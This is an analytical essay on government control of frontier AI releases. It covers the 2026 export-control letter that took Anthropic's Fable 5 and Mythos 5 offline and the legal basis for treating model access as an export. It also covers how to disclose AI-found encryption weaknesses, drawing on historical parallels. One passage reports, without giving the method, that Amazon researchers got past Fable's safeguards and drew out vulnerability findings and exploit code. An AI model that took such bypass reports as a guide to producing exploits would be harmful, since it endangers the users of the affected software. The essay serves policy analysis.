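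OpenAI avoids this drift by measuring biological risk against the tools available in 2021. But a fixed baseline can lead a developer to withhold capabilities already freely available. Developers could report both how much risk a release adds to that from existing models and how far the total has risen since a fixed date. The first figure would show whether withholding this model would achieve anything, and the second whether the series as a whole had become dangerous.

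This would still leave nobody responsible for the total. In the example, the fourth developer could fairly say that its model added no more than each of the three before it, and that a competitor would soon publish something similar. Holding back would give defenders time, which helps where they can use it to make repairs, but one developer could not stop the series alone. Mandatory testing of the kind Amodei proposes could stop it only if the testers applied the same fixed baseline to every developer.

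## What can governments restrict, and how have they used that power?

No US federal law requires a developer to get permission before releasing an AI model. But in June 2026 the government made Anthropic withdraw two models and had OpenAI limit one model to about 20 customers. It used direct requests to the companies and export controls, which restrict sending goods, software and technical knowledge abroad.

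### A voluntary review

President Trump had planned to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked parts of it. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) cites reports that David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders called him before he postponed it. On 2 June he signed a narrower version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

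Under this order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides whether a model is skilled enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials measure that skill with classified tests. A developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days and work with officials to select "trusted partners" for early use. The order does not authorise compulsory licences for new models.

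In the official text, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to its other trusted partners, though news reports often described them as a review before public release. The government gets the model first, the partners second and the public last, with no limit on how long the partners' stage may take. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) notes that this closely resembles a mandatory Biden-era requirement that Trump's administration revoked in January 2025.

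### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence and threatening criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order applied to foreign nationals both inside the United States and abroad, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

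According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later learned that the government had seen a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

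Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from China's Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and similarly found no risk beyond those other public models already posed, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

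The two sides also disagree about what happened before the letter. A person close to Anthropic said the government had tested Fable and approved its release, the Miami Herald reported. The administration said Anthropic failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

On 18 June, two Republicans and two Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick for his evidence. Their questions in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) included whether other models had the same ability and whether Anthropic had been offered a chance to fix the problem first.

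### A list of approved users

On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions. Anthropic could again provide Mythos 5 to organisations on a list attached to his letter, and to those organisations' foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees also regained access. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

Fable 5 stayed offline, so Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. This makes some sense, because officials could check a short list of Mythos users but not the general public. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos for its other partners, including those abroad.

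OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on the same day as the partial lifting. It first released the model to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about the partners' participation, but O'Brien reports that the administration had approved them. The company had rated Sol below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and wanted a broad release. It said this process should not become the "long-term default", and released the model more widely in July.

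### Gold Eagle and the dispute over who decides

In mid-July the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump had ordered in June. It receives reports from companies and agencies, coordinates the checking, and helps decide which flaws to repair first. This coordination can keep two organisations from searching the same code while something more important goes unexamined. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) noted that the government had not explained how companies could join or how it would protect its information about unrepaired flaws.

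That week CNBC reported that officials were deciding which companies could use the newest models. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reprints the story, in which one unnamed source said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of these approvals. A White House official denied that the government approved releases and said companies alone decided their timing and scope.

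The official documents support part of the denial. They give Gold Eagle no role in choosing who gets a model, and the June order lets companies decide whether to involve the government. But Lutnick had already given Anthropic a list of permitted users, and he had said publicly that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports.

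Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. He told a House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary procedure, according to S&P Global (2026). Developers could still refuse to take part, but they had seen how the government might respond.

### From an unpublished framework to an accord

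An official confirmed that the administration had finished the detailed rules for the voluntary reviews by its 1 August deadline, but did not describe them (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would use it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). It had still not published the text as of 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

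More than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish an AI review framework. Officials had shown it to selected technology companies but had generally left out small and open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Small developers who had not seen the rules could hardly prepare for a review.

On 29 September Trump turned to self-regulation. Six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). They promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an external auditor and review by a board committee. The accord has no formal means of enforcement (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). The government also set up a task force, which is studying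 whether existing liability laws could hold AI companies responsible for harm.

At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to have their board committees meet by then. These are the first public deadlines under the accord, but they cover how companies monitor their models, not who may use them. The accord also does not prevent Commerce from sending another letter like the one to Anthropic.

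### Is an answer from a model an export?

American export law covers technical information as well as physical goods. If an engineer in California shows a controlled chip design to a colleague from another country, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that country, even though the design never leaves the building.

BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, requiring it to get a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic and said the law did not require them to. This process lets officials act within hours in an emergency, but it also lets them impose a major restriction without publishing a rule or explaining their evidence.

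Lutnick cited two powers. The first, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second allows BIS to require a licence if an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use these powers against every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

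The legal basis also depends on whether Commerce wants to control a model's weights or its use. A customer of a hosted model receives its answers without receiving the weights, which are the technology itself. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 BIS advised companies that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think BIS lacks that power.

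The government's best reply is that repeated access might count as a transfer of the technology, because it allows distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed in court. The rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can reconstruct some of the source code from it with much effort. If that possibility does not make object code an export, the possibility of distillation probably does not make a model's answers exports either.

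The same essay considers a narrower theory from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, under which a model's answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. This theory could support limits on certain kinds of answers, but it fits the June letter poorly because Lutnick restricted the whole model, including its help with essays and spreadsheets.

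Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, challenged the letter in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the case may never settle the question.

### The withdrawn rule on weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control weights through a published rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It created an export category for the weights of closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad, with exceptions for some allies. The rule did not cover open weights, because American export controls generally exempt published information.

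A limit on training computation is easy to apply, since developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. But computation is a poor measure of danger, because a large model may be bad at hacking, and a developer can distil a dangerous model into a smaller one that falls below the limit.

The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before most of its requirements took effect. Harvard Law Review calls this a rescission, while Mayer Brown calls it a policy of not enforcing the rule. In either case, Commerce could not rely on the new category when it wrote to Anthropic. The category would have helped little even if it had been available, because it covered transfers of weights and not a model's answers to customers.

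### The fight over encryption

The United States had tried to control the export of software before. Until 1996 it classed strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them, as a munition. Companies usually had to weaken the encryption in software they sold abroad. Exported web browsers used 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values, while the American versions used 128-bit keys. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, broke a message protected by a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 workstations.

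Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free encryption program, in 1991. People soon copied it to computers abroad, and federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case without charges. His supporters published the program's source code as a book. The export rules did not restrict printed books, so people overseas could legally buy the book, scan its pages and rebuild the software.

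Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence, and he sued in 1995. The trial court and the appeals court both ruled that source code was a form of speech and that the licensing system violated the Constitution. The appeals court then withdrew its 1999 ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the case produced no binding appeals court decision.

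Under the new rules of January 2000, companies could export ordinary encryption products of any strength to most countries after a single government review. Programmers could post source code online if they notified the government.

The weak encryption outlasted the policy because many websites continued to support the old export settings so that old browsers could connect. In March 2015 researchers described an attack called FREAK, in which an intruder interfered with the start of a connection and made both computers use a weak 512-bit key of a different type. Someone could break that key in about seven hours with roughly $100 of rented computing. Researchers announced a similar attack, Logjam, two months later. A restriction meant for foreigners had left Americans' connections vulnerable 15 years after the government largely abandoned it.

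### What the comparison can and cannot explain

Encryption programs and model weights are both files, so one copy abroad is enough to defeat an export control. Both can also have foreign substitutes. In July 2026, just over two weeks after Fable returned, Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which performed nearly as well as Fable and GPT-5.6. Sacks responded that other countries "won't play by our rules".

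The harm to domestic users is similar too. A company that cannot easily separate Americans from foreigners may have to give everyone the worse product, and in Anthropic's case everyone lost all access to the models.

The comparison fails on secrecy because Zimmermann let people copy his program, whereas Anthropic keeps its weights on computers it controls. A government can therefore enforce limits on a closed-weight model much more easily than it could on PGP, provided nobody steals the weights. Also, few organisations can afford to develop a frontier model, while a skilled programmer could write an encryption program from published mathematics.

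Bernstein's free-speech argument is also weaker for closed weights. He wanted to publish his work for others to read, but Anthropic does not want to publish its weights, and people cannot read them the way they read source code. A developer that wanted to publish its weights would have a better claim. Legion LegalTech argued instead that the model's answers are information the law protects.

### Duties in Europe, California and New York

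Other laws place duties on developers before anything goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act all cover the most advanced models, but they differ in how much they require.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
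| Testing | Developers must test models, including through simulated attacks, and reduce serious risks | Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and summarise the results at release | Large developers must publish a safety framework |
| Security of weights | Developers must adequately protect the model and the equipment that holds it | Large developers must describe how they secure unreleased weights | Developers must cover security in their framework |
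| Power to withdraw a model | Yes | No | No |

The European law is the strictest. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the limit in the withdrawn American rule. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict or recall a model. But the law does not define "adequate" security. A voluntary code calls for defences against insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. Developers largely decide for themselves how to defend against state-backed attackers, who are the most capable.

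California mainly requires developers to publish their plans and follow them. This lets outsiders check developers against their plans, but a developer with a weak security plan can comply by describing it honestly. The law also treats unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A foreign government could therefore steal a developer's weights, and the developer would have no duty to report the theft under that provision until someone was killed or injured as a result.

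The future of the state laws is uncertain. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes a draft bill from members of both parties in Congress that would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

### Should officials choose who gets a model?

Governments know things that developers do not. An intelligence agency may know that a hostile state is searching for flaws in a particular kind of power-plant equipment, and could direct a new model's first users towards that equipment. A government can also impose the same limits on every developer in its territory, so a cautious company does not lose customers to a careless one. Voters can remove a government, but nobody elected Anthropic or OpenAI to decide which hospitals get better defences. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process based on technical evidence.

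The United States used few of these advantages in June. Lutnick restricted one company's models while other companies' models with the same demonstrated ability stayed available. He gave no public evidence, so neither voters nor Congress could judge his decision. Kessler told Congress the government had made its own assessment, and he pointed to CAISI, Commerce's centre for testing AI models. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers considered both its old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

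Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out favouritism. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised concerns about the use of AI in war, and Anthropic was suing the government. This does not prove that Lutnick acted for political reasons, and the limits on OpenAI in the same month are some evidence against it. But a rejected company or customer had no published standard to appeal to. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, complained that appointees were choosing users with "No law. No process. No oversight."

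Delay can also shorten the head start that a staged release is meant to give defenders. If attackers will have a comparable model in four months, a 30-day review takes a quarter of that time from any defender who must wait. The government can use those days to protect its own systems, but a bank or a browser maker gains nothing until it gets the model. Officials could reduce this loss by letting the most important defenders start using the model during the review.

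Restrictions can also leave foreign defenders without access to a model. The European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos the day before Trump signed his order. The letter of 12 June named only newer models, so it did not directly cancel that agreement, but it showed that Washington could cut off an ally without warning. Axios reported that the shutdown had weakened allies' cyber defences. The first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were American. American computers also run software made and maintained abroad, so leaving its makers without the model can harm Americans too.

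These problems are stronger objections to the method than to a government role. A law could set a published threshold, give officials a fixed time to act, require them to show the developer their evidence, and apply the same test to every company. It could keep an emergency power for when a public process would be too slow, but require a court or Congress to renew each order after a few weeks. The June letter has a weaker legal basis than such a law would, because it relies on the theory that access is an export. If a court rejects that theory, officials may have no usable power when a model poses a much clearer danger than Fable did.

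Even a good law would have limited reach. The American government can order a company such as Anthropic to switch off a hosted model, but it has no similar power over weights that a Chinese developer has published.

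## What if the danger lies in a discovery rather than in a model?

A developer that restricts a model must still decide what to do with the discoveries it has made with it. A new method of breaking encryption may fit in a few pages, and anyone who understands those pages can use the method without the model. Anthropic faced this decision in November 2026, after its models found a weakness in the mathematics behind two new encryption standards.

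### What Anthropic found

Public-key encryption lets two computers communicate privately without first sharing a secret key. It relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, for example, depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a very large number. A big enough quantum computer, which calculates with quantum states instead of ordinary bits, could solve this problem. Nobody has built such a machine yet, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has issued standards for post-quantum encryption, which should withstand one.

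Two of these standards are ML-KEM, which helps computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Both use lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. The designers chose structured lattices, whose regular pattern speeds up the calculations but might also help an attacker.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on work by unreleased Claude models. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), one paper describes a quantum algorithm that is asymptotically faster than earlier methods, which means it is faster once the lattice is large enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old method takes 2^(n/4) steps for an n-dimensional lattice and a new one takes 2^(100√n). The new method is faster only above 160,000 dimensions. At 1,000 dimensions, the old method takes 2^250 steps and the new one about 2^3162.

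The real attack is also far from practical. Three researchers who reviewed the paper estimated that the attack would need a quantum computer with at least 2^1000 qubits, the basic units of such a machine, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). That number has 302 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

Anthropic still considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest systems available, but it has less confidence in the long-term security of structured lattices. The other three papers increased its confidence in unstructured lattices, which are slower to use. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, agreed that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard. The group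 expects researchers to improve the attack, but advised organisations to keep adopting the new standards because a much smaller quantum computer could break the old systems.

### The NSA's warning and the unpublished findings

On 2 December the NSA announced that leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting some encryption in current use, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. The agency called this a "significant threat" and told operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum encryption faster. The same day, it and two other government bodies said in a milder joint statement that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Both statements could be true if an attack now requires far fewer resources than before but still more than anyone has. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google,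 Microsoft and OpenAI, publicly supported the call to change encryption.

The more alarming reports rely on unnamed sources. A US official told The Wall Street Journal that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published, according to Hindustan Times' copy of the article, *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The Financial Times also attributed the warning to private findings by OpenAI and Anthropic. A separate discovery is plausible because Anthropic's published attack concerns the post-quantum standards that the NSA was telling people to adopt. A new weakness in the older systems would better explain the NSA's urgency.

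The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. Faisal (2026) writes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the agency made the request before rumours of a breakthrough spread online. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request by 4 December. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* that the NSA had reportedly spent months using AI to examine encryption standards and was keeping the results secret. OpenAI had reportedly already isolated its cryptography research from the rest of the company.

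Press accounts also say that RSA-2048, a version of RSA widely used in banking, remains unbroken. The joint government statement fits this, since a practical attack on RSA-2048 would be immediate and widespread. But the public cannot check the claim because the findings have not been published.

### Telling defenders without telling attackers

Coordinated disclosure works well when few people need to make the repair. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic had told HAWK's designers in June and given advance copies to the US government and industry partners. No software patch could remove the flaw in HAWK's design, but the designers could still change the design because no working system relied on it yet.

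A flaw in encryption already in use is much harder to repair. Many applications and devices contain their own encryption software, so organisations must find and update each one. US agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, until the end of 2031 to change those systems' signatures, and until 2035 to convert most other systems. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) lists a pilot project that need not finish until December 2027. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the requirement for new national security purchases starts sooner, on 1 January 2027.

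Organisations need a warning, because few will spend years replacing their encryption without a reason. Waiting also does irreversible damage. Intelligence agencies can copy encrypted messages now and store them until they can read them, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later", as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* explains. Switching to new encryption later does not protect the copies already stored.

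One compromise is to announce the remedy and withhold the attack, as the NSA did in December. This works if defenders need the same remedy whatever the flaw is, but it could mislead them if the flaw lies in the remedy. A bank about to adopt lattice-based encryption needs to know whether lattices are still safe. Steven Murdoch, a computer scientist at University College London, said there was "no obvious replacement" if they were not, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. The review group recommends combining two systems based on different mathematics, so that an attacker must break both, and building software so that engineers can easily replace either one. The bank would then have some protection even if nobody could tell it which system was weak.

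Google used another compromise in March 2026, when it published estimates of the quantum computing resources needed to attack the cryptography that protects cryptocurrencies. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (2026), Google withheld the details of the attack but supplied a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a claim without learning the method behind it. The proof let defenders check that the warning was justified, but it also let potential attackers confirm that a better method existed.

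### What a hint gives away

Knowing that a problem has a solution makes searching for one much more worthwhile, and a hint about where to look saves work. Suppose a research team has 1,000 equally promising ideas, only one of which works. On average, the team will try about 500 before it succeeds. If a hint rules out all but ten, the team will try five or six. When the hint also reveals that an AI model made the discovery, every laboratory with a similar model learns that its own might be able to make it too.

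Outsiders could tell from the NSA's warning that AI companies had found something that affected encryption in current use, and that post-quantum encryption was the remedy. Dev Ojha, a cryptographer, inferred that somebody had reduced the cost of an attack from an impossible sum to perhaps tens or hundreds of trillions of dollars, according to The Blaze's *Is your private data safe?* (2026). Other experts connected the warning with 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography, a common alternative to RSA. They were all guessing, but a rival laboratory could use the same reasoning to choose what to work on first.

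Private briefings can give selected defenders more detail, but they also let more people know there is a secret. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" important but could not yet share all the details. His post encouraged other companies to act, but also confirmed to any attacker that there were details to discover.

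### How the secret got out

Anthropic gave its lattice findings to several cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publication, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. It had a good reason, since outside experts could find mistakes and judge the danger, but they also had to discuss the work and prepare a response. Other researchers heard about the findings after a workshop on lattices at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in mid-November.

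On Friday 27 November Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, wrote that a "major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis" was coming but would not endanger systems in use. On Sunday Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the new review group's website, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Hours later, an organiser of the MIT workshop changed the title of a session from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion". People took the change as further evidence that something was being hidden.

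By then there were rumours that an AI laboratory had broken RSA-2048. Elon Musk said he had heard this from a few people, and Germany's cybersecurity agency examined the claim. Outsiders had worked out that Anthropic had a result about cryptography, but many were wrong about which systems it affected.

Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, said publicly that the result did not affect Bitcoin or Ethereum as currently used. He later asked why Anthropic had left this to "random folks like me". The criticism seems fair, because Aaronson had already revealed that there was a breakthrough and that deployed systems were safe. Anthropic could have confirmed both facts on Friday without helping attackers much. For a more dangerous discovery, even a list of unaffected systems would narrow attackers' search.

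### Nuclear fission and the silence in the journals

Physicists faced a similar problem in 1939. German chemists had split the uranium atom at the end of 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that if each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split more atoms in a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was studying the same question, to suggest that physicists might have to withhold their results.

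Joliot's team published evidence of the neutrons in March. Szilard and his colleagues then sent a firmer proposal, but Joliot refused, replying that it came too late because the press had already reported related American work. In April his team estimated that each split released about 3.5 neutrons. The estimate was too high, but it still suggested that a chain reaction was possible. By the end of the month, two groups of German scientists had written to their government about the uses of uranium.

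Szilard's appeal failed because one unwilling laboratory could defeat it. A later embargo had more success. In June 1940 the American journal Physical Review published the discovery of element 93, a step towards plutonium, and British scientists objected. The American physicist Gregory Breit then organised a committee, and journal editors sent it papers on fission. Authors agreed to delay publication, and some of their papers appeared only after the war. By then, many leading researchers were in countries at war with Germany or sympathetic to those countries, so they had a common reason to keep quiet.

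The most valuable secret may have been a measurement of graphite. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In 1940 Enrico Fermi and Szilard found that pure graphite would probably do this, and Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish. In 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured a higher absorption than pure graphite has, probably because his graphite contained impurities. The German project chose heavy water instead, which was scarce and came mainly from one plant in Norway. If Fermi had published, the Germans could have noticed the error. Historians disagree about how much the secrecy mattered, because German officials may have known that purer graphite would work but thought it too expensive.

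The embargo also alerted a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov. In early 1942 he searched foreign journals for responses to his own work on fission, found none, and noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin in April. His letter probably did not decide Soviet policy on its own, since spies had already sent reports from Britain.

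Analysts at SemiAnalysis reasoned in much the same way in November 2026. OpenAI had published hundreds of mathematical results, and they called cryptography "ominously absent" from them. The company may have had nothing to report in that field. But people are more likely to notice that an important area is missing when a laboratory publishes widely in mathematics than when it rarely publishes.

### Britain's secret invention of public-key encryption

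GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, invented public-key encryption before anyone published the idea. In 1970 one of its researchers, James Ellis, showed that two people could in principle communicate secretly without sharing a key beforehand. Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973 that was essentially RSA. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line.

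Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea and a key-agreement method like Williamson's in 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT announced RSA in 1977. Outsiders had rediscovered Ellis's idea after six years, Cocks's method after about four and Williamson's after about two. They had no hint from GCHQ, which acknowledged its work only in 1997, shortly after Ellis died.

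GCHQ gained little from its secrecy, because it hardly used the invention in those years. Computer networks were spreading and their users needed a way to exchange keys, so capable people elsewhere had a reason to work on the same problem. The invention was also mainly defensive, and keeping it secret delayed a tool that banks and private citizens could have used to protect themselves.

### The attack that IBM kept quiet

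IBM kept a cryptographic secret for much longer. In the early 1970s it was designing the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. By 1974 its researchers had discovered a powerful attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the encrypted versions differ. Differences that appear more often than chance would predict reveal information about the key.

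IBM designed the substitution tables in DES, which scramble small groups of bits, to weaken an attack that relied on certain patterns being common. The NSA already knew of the attack, and IBM agreed to keep it secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it and published it around 1990. It broke several other ciphers, but against full-strength DES it was barely better than trying every key. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained in 1994 that publishing the attack earlier would have revealed a method that worked against many ciphers and weakened the United States' lead in cryptography.

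The secret lasted about 16 years partly because few people outside governments studied cipher design in the 1970s. IBM had also repaired DES before anyone used it, so its users were protected from the attack whether or not they knew about it. Users of other ciphers lacked this protection. The designers of FEAL, a Japanese cipher published in 1987, unknowingly left it vulnerable to the same attack.

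Secrecy also made a sound design look suspicious. IBM and the NSA would not explain how they had chosen the tables, so critics wondered whether the agency had planted a weakness. The critics were wrong about the tables, but they had no way to know for over a decade. In 2026 the NSA again asked people to change their encryption without explaining all its reasons, and it could expect some of the same distrust.

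### The bird flu papers

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference that his team had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch and spread flu much as people do, so scientists use them to study it. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread from person to person. Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had made a hybrid virus that spread in a similar way.

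Both teams had submitted papers to journals. In December the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Flu researchers also announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, but the pause lasted about a year.

The board's plan required a way to give the missing details to health officials and vaccine researchers while keeping them from everyone else, but nobody had such a system ready. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing the full papers after a delay. In March the board reviewed revised versions and heard new evidence, including that Fouchier's ferrets had not died after catching the virus through the air. It also heard that the details could help scientists watch for dangerous mutations in wild viruses. The board reversed its advice, unanimously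 for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

The delay gave governments time to write rules for such research, but it produced no new defence against the virus. It also came too late to hide the main result. Fouchier had already told the conference that the experiment was possible, and two teams had reached similar results at about the same time, which suggested that others could too.

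### When withholding works

These cases differ mainly in how many people could make the discovery and in what the delay allowed defenders to do.

| Finding | Who else could find it | How long secrecy lasted | What defenders did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite measurements | A few well-equipped physics laboratories | About five years | The Allies built reactors first |
| Public-key encryption | A growing number of university researchers | Two to six years | Almost nothing |
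| Differential cryptanalysis | A few cipher designers, mostly in governments | About 16 years | IBM had already strengthened DES |
| H5N1 experiments | Several flu laboratories | Less than a year for the details | Governments wrote research rules |

Withholding a finding helped defenders most when few people could discover it, rediscovery was slow and a repair was under way. The graphite secret is an exception, because nobody had a defence against the atomic bomb. The Allies wanted to build the bomb before Germany did, so delaying Germany could still help them.

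Keeping a discovery secret for a long time does not help defenders if nobody uses that time to prepare. GCHQ hid Ellis's idea for longer than Science and Nature held back the H5N1 details, but this protected almost nobody. The DES secret was very valuable to DES users because IBM had built in the fix from the start.

### When several laboratories run similar models

AI weakens the first two conditions. Suppose a developer keeps an attack secret, and each of n rival laboratories has a probability p of finding it in any given month. If the rivals search independently, the chance that none has found it after t months is:

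chance of secrecy = (1 − p)^(n × t)

| Rival laboratories | Secret after a year if p is 2% | Secret after a year if p is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 28% |
| 3 | 48% | 2% |
| 5 | 30% | 0.2% |

The percentages are invented, but they show why the number of laboratories matters and why a hint can do so much damage. If five rivals each have a 2 percent chance per month of making the discovery, the chance that it stays secret for a year is 30 percent. A hint that raises each rival's monthly chance to 10 percent reduces the chance of secrecy to almost zero.

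Different laboratories' models learn from similar data and use similar methods, so their searches are not independent and they may all miss the same idea. But when one model finds an attack, the discovery is evidence that other current models could find it too. A laboratory that finds an attack should therefore expect it to stay secret for less time than the laboratory would have predicted before the discovery.

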